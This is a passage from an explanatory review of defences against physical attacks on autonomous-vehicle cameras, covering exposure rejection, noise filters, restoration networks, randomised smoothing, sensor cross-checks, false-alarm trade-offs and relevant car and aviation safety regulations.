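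The prototype by Domeke and colleagues compares the brightness of each of three exposures with an undisturbed or recent reference. If an exposure differs too much, the prototype excludes it or gives it almost no weight, and builds the picture from the rest. The researchers tested it in their own image-processing software on simulated night scenes.

The prototype rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected an undisturbed one. The median brightness error in the finished picture fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. Some error remained, plausibly because the long exposure contains most of the information about dark areas.

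The test favoured the defence, because Domeke and colleagues corrupted only the long exposure and the prototype can reject no more than one exposure. They did not test pulses that disturb two exposures, or one other than the long exposure. They also did not run the defence in commercial cameras, whose firmware gives no access to the separate exposures. The software added a median of 109 milliseconds per picture, longer than three frames at 30 frames a second, although they had not optimised it for speed.

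Ordinary events can cause contradictions too. When oncoming headlights appear between two exposures, for instance, the camera may discard an accurate exposure. The picture then has a smaller dynamic range when the scene contains both very bright and very dark areas.

### Why noise reduction leaves stripes behind

An image signal processor (ISP) already reduces noise, but its filters rely on most of a damaged pixel's neighbours being undamaged. A *median filter*, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle of the sorted values in a small window around it. With a 3×3 window, the filter removes a single false pixel, and even a single false row, which contributes only three of the nine values. But if the false stripe is two rows high, a window centred on one of its pixels contains six false values, so the median is false as well.

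A 7×7 window can remove stripes up to three rows high, because they make up only 21 of its 49 values. It also removes real lines of that height, such as a distant stop line. A stripe four rows high survives. The purple stripes from lost rows can be hundreds of rows high, and the filter leaves them in place because every pixel inside them matches its neighbours.

A *bilateral filter* averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. This smooths small fluctuations while preserving large differences, which are usually the edges of objects. The edge of a strong stripe is also a large difference, so the filter preserves it, and sharpening may then make the edge stand out more.

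Restoration networks can use more of the picture, and earlier frames too. Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides (*DriveGuard*, 2021) trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. They damaged about three-quarters of the training pictures with random noise, false lines and blanked-out regions, and trained the network to reproduce the clean originals. They left the rest undamaged so that the network would also learn not to alter good pictures.

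The best version received both the previous and current frames. The researchers passed the restored images to DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The table gives DeepLabv3's average results on simulated driving images over five noise levels, from none to extreme. *Overlap* is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover.

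| Method | Correctly labelled pixels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 52.8% | 24.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 54.5% | 19.9% |
| Plain autoencoder | 52.9% | 20.2% |
| Autoencoder that passes fine detail directly to later layers | 61.5% | 26.3% |
| The same, with the previous frame | 67.9% | 30.2% |

On undamaged pictures, DeepLabv3 had about the same pixel accuracy with the best version as without it, 74.9%. That version was also the only one that could restore blanked-out regions and lines, because a single damaged frame did not contain the missing information. In one example, it recovered a road marking from the previous frame.

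A restored picture can score well on the usual measures of image quality and still cause errors in the network that processes it next. The median filter's pictures had a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels, close to the best autoencoder's 29.0, but the share of pixels that DeepLabv3 labelled correctly was 15 percentage points lower.

Copying from the previous frame helps only if that frame still shows what the current one has lost. If a stripe stays at the same height for a second, the previous frame is usually missing the same part of the image. A restoration network might also fill a gap with plausible empty road when a pedestrian has just stepped into that area. Papachristodoulou and colleagues added all their noise in software, so *DriveGuard* is untested against real radio interference or lasers.

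### What training and smoothing can promise

Restoration has a practical advantage over retraining because one restored picture can serve several networks, while each network has to be retrained separately. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with simulated stripes, retraining recovered only part of the lost detection performance. The published results do not include the retrained detectors' scores on clean pictures, so the effect of retraining on detection in normal driving is unknown.

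Training on one disturbance may also give little protection against another, and an attacker can choose one that the training left out. Purple stripes, for example, have sharp edges and wrong colours, which motion blur lacks.

*Randomised smoothing* offers a guarantee instead of an average improvement. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all, and outputs the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a label wins with a probability of $p$, no change to the picture shorter than

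$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the output. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Length and $\Phi^{-1}$ have the same meaning as in the comparison with digital adversarial examples.

With strong added noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a label that wins in 99% of copies, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. This is meaningful against an optimised perturbation that changes every value by a tiny amount. But if each changed value differs by 0.2, the guarantee covers changes to only 33 values, or 11 full-colour pixels. Changing all 672 values in one row of a 224-pixel-wide picture by 0.2 gives a length of 5.2.

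Stripes that change a third of such a picture by 0.2 have a length of about 45. To cover them at the same 99%, the system would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 19, or 19 times the full range from black to white. No network could recognise anything in a picture with that much noise. The smoothed classifier may still classify a striped picture correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

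Computing the certificate is also slow. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to certify it, while a camera running at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. In its basic form, the guarantee covers a single label for the whole picture, not the boxes that an object detector draws.

### Comparing frames, cameras and sensors

The driving software can also look for contradictions between sources. Comparing consecutive frames easily reveals a sudden blinding of the camera, but it caught few light stripes in the 2021 tests by Köhler and colleagues. A stripe detector would have to avoid flagging kerbs, bridges and blinds.

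A second camera helps if the disturbance affects only one of the two. Radio interference from a device attached to one camera may leave the other unaffected, but a lamp can shine into both.

How software can check a camera against lidar or radar depends on how it combines the sensors' data. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data, from late fusion, which detects objects separately for each sensor and then matches the results. In late fusion, the software can flag an object that the lidar detected but the camera did not. In early fusion, the network may already have mixed the corrupted image with the good data, so the check has to happen before the data are merged. Their survey lists the lack of defences that check consistency between sensors as a research gap.

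Domeke and colleagues warn that a system may keep relying on a damaged camera as long as its data has the right format and no fault indicator is active.

Unlike a disagreement between two sensors, an alarm from the black pixels would identify the faulty sensor, because it concerns only the camera. The software could then give the camera's results less weight in the combined estimate.

### False alarms and attackers who know the defence

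An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can do something safer than continue. A car can slow down, increase its following distance, ask the driver to take over, or pull over. An aircraft can abandon its approach. A drone that depends on its camera has fewer options, because it may drift if it hovers and may land somewhere dangerous if it descends.

Each of these responses has its own risks, so false alarms matter. At an equal error rate of 2.7%, the black-pixel alarm would falsely flag an undisturbed frame about 0.8 times a second at 30 frames a second. Nobody could drive a car that braked each time. Zhang and colleagues propose combining several frames. If errors are independent, the effect is large:

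| Consecutive flagged frames needed | Average time between false alarms | Delay at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 second | 0.03 s |
| 3 | 29 minutes | 0.10 s |
| 5 | 28 days of continuous driving | 0.17 s |

Even with five frames, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce about 150 false alarms daily. If real attacks are rare, almost every alarm will be false.

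Zhang and colleagues calculate that the probability of 30 false alarms in a row, or of missing an attack in 30 consecutive frames, is about 10⁻⁴⁷. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is also doubtful. Whatever causes one false alarm, such as a strong broadcast transmitter beside the road, is likely to affect the next frame too. Misses can also cluster. An error rate of 2.7% across many attack settings could mean that a few settings escape detection nearly every time, and an attacker who found one could keep using it.

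A well-informed attacker can therefore stay below the detection threshold, which limits the strength of the disturbance and probably the harm, or try to defeat the mitigation. The attacker might overcome exposure rejection by disturbing more exposures than the software can discard. If the system uses a restoration network, an attacker with access to the data could optimise a perturbation for that network too.

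An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. Making an object detector miss a particular pedestrian takes a suitable disturbance at the right moment, but almost any strong signal will trigger an alarm. If the car responds by stopping in its lane, the attacker can easily use the defence to block a road or cause a rear-end collision.

A graded response limits what an attacker gains from a short disturbance. A car could slow slightly after a brief alarm, rely more on radar if the alarm continues, and pull over only if its sensors no longer provide enough information to drive. An attacker with a strong enough signal can still force a camera-dependent vehicle to stop, but a controlled stop at the roadside is usually better than driving on with false images.

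### What safety rules test

Rules on electromagnetic compatibility address the related problem of whether a vehicle keeps working near ordinary transmitters. UN Regulation 10, which applies to cars in Europe and many other countries, requires that functions such as steering and braking not fail when the vehicle is exposed to a field of about 30 volts per metre over most of the tested frequency range.

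An attacker's transmitter can exceed this level at close range. Far from a simple antenna, a transmitter with a power of $P$ watts produces a field of about

$$E = \frac{\sqrt{30P}}{d}$$

volts per metre at a distance of $d$ metres. For 3 watts, this is 30 volts per metre at about 32 centimetres. At 5 centimetres the formula gives 190, although it is only a rough guide so close to the antenna. Most of the experiments on CMOS cameras used such short distances, so a camera could pass the vehicle test and still fail in them. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that systems with shielding, filtering and grounding that complied with the usual standards remained vulnerable to deliberate interference.

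A test that checks only whether the camera keeps delivering frames will pass a camera whose frames are full of stripes. A radio test also cannot show how the camera responds to lasers or sound.

UN Regulation 155, which covers deliberate attacks, requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system and to assess and reduce the risks to each type of vehicle. Its annex of example threats includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, which a carmaker could reasonably take to include cameras. The regulation does not specify a radio field, lamp or sound level for testing them. The outcome depends on the carmaker's own risk assessment, which can follow the method in the industry standard ISO 21434. Kühr and colleagues used that standard to rate published camera attacks, so such an assessment is possible in practice.

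Aircraft face tougher radio tests than cars because they fly past powerful radars and broadcast transmitters. Under the rules on *high-intensity radiated fields*, systems must withstand much stronger fields than those in cars if their failure would prevent a safe flight and landing. These fields briefly peak at up to 3,000 volts per metre at some radar frequencies. A camera that only assists the pilot may have to meet a lower standard. The rules assume that the transmitters are outside the aircraft and are not being used to deceive it. Separate certification rules cover deliberate electronic attacks on large aeroplanes, but the industry usually defines these attacks to include malware and forged data, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming.

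Rules for machine learning in aviation are still developing. In a 2026 summary of its approach, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), systems that act under human oversight (Level 2), and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02, published in March 2024, gives guidance for the first two levels. A proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3.

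In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include resistance to attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A deliberately disturbed camera image could fall under this requirement, but EASA's summary of the proposal mentions neither cameras nor deliberate interference. EASA's terms of reference for the rules list Part-IS, an existing information security regulation, as related legislation. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due in 2026.
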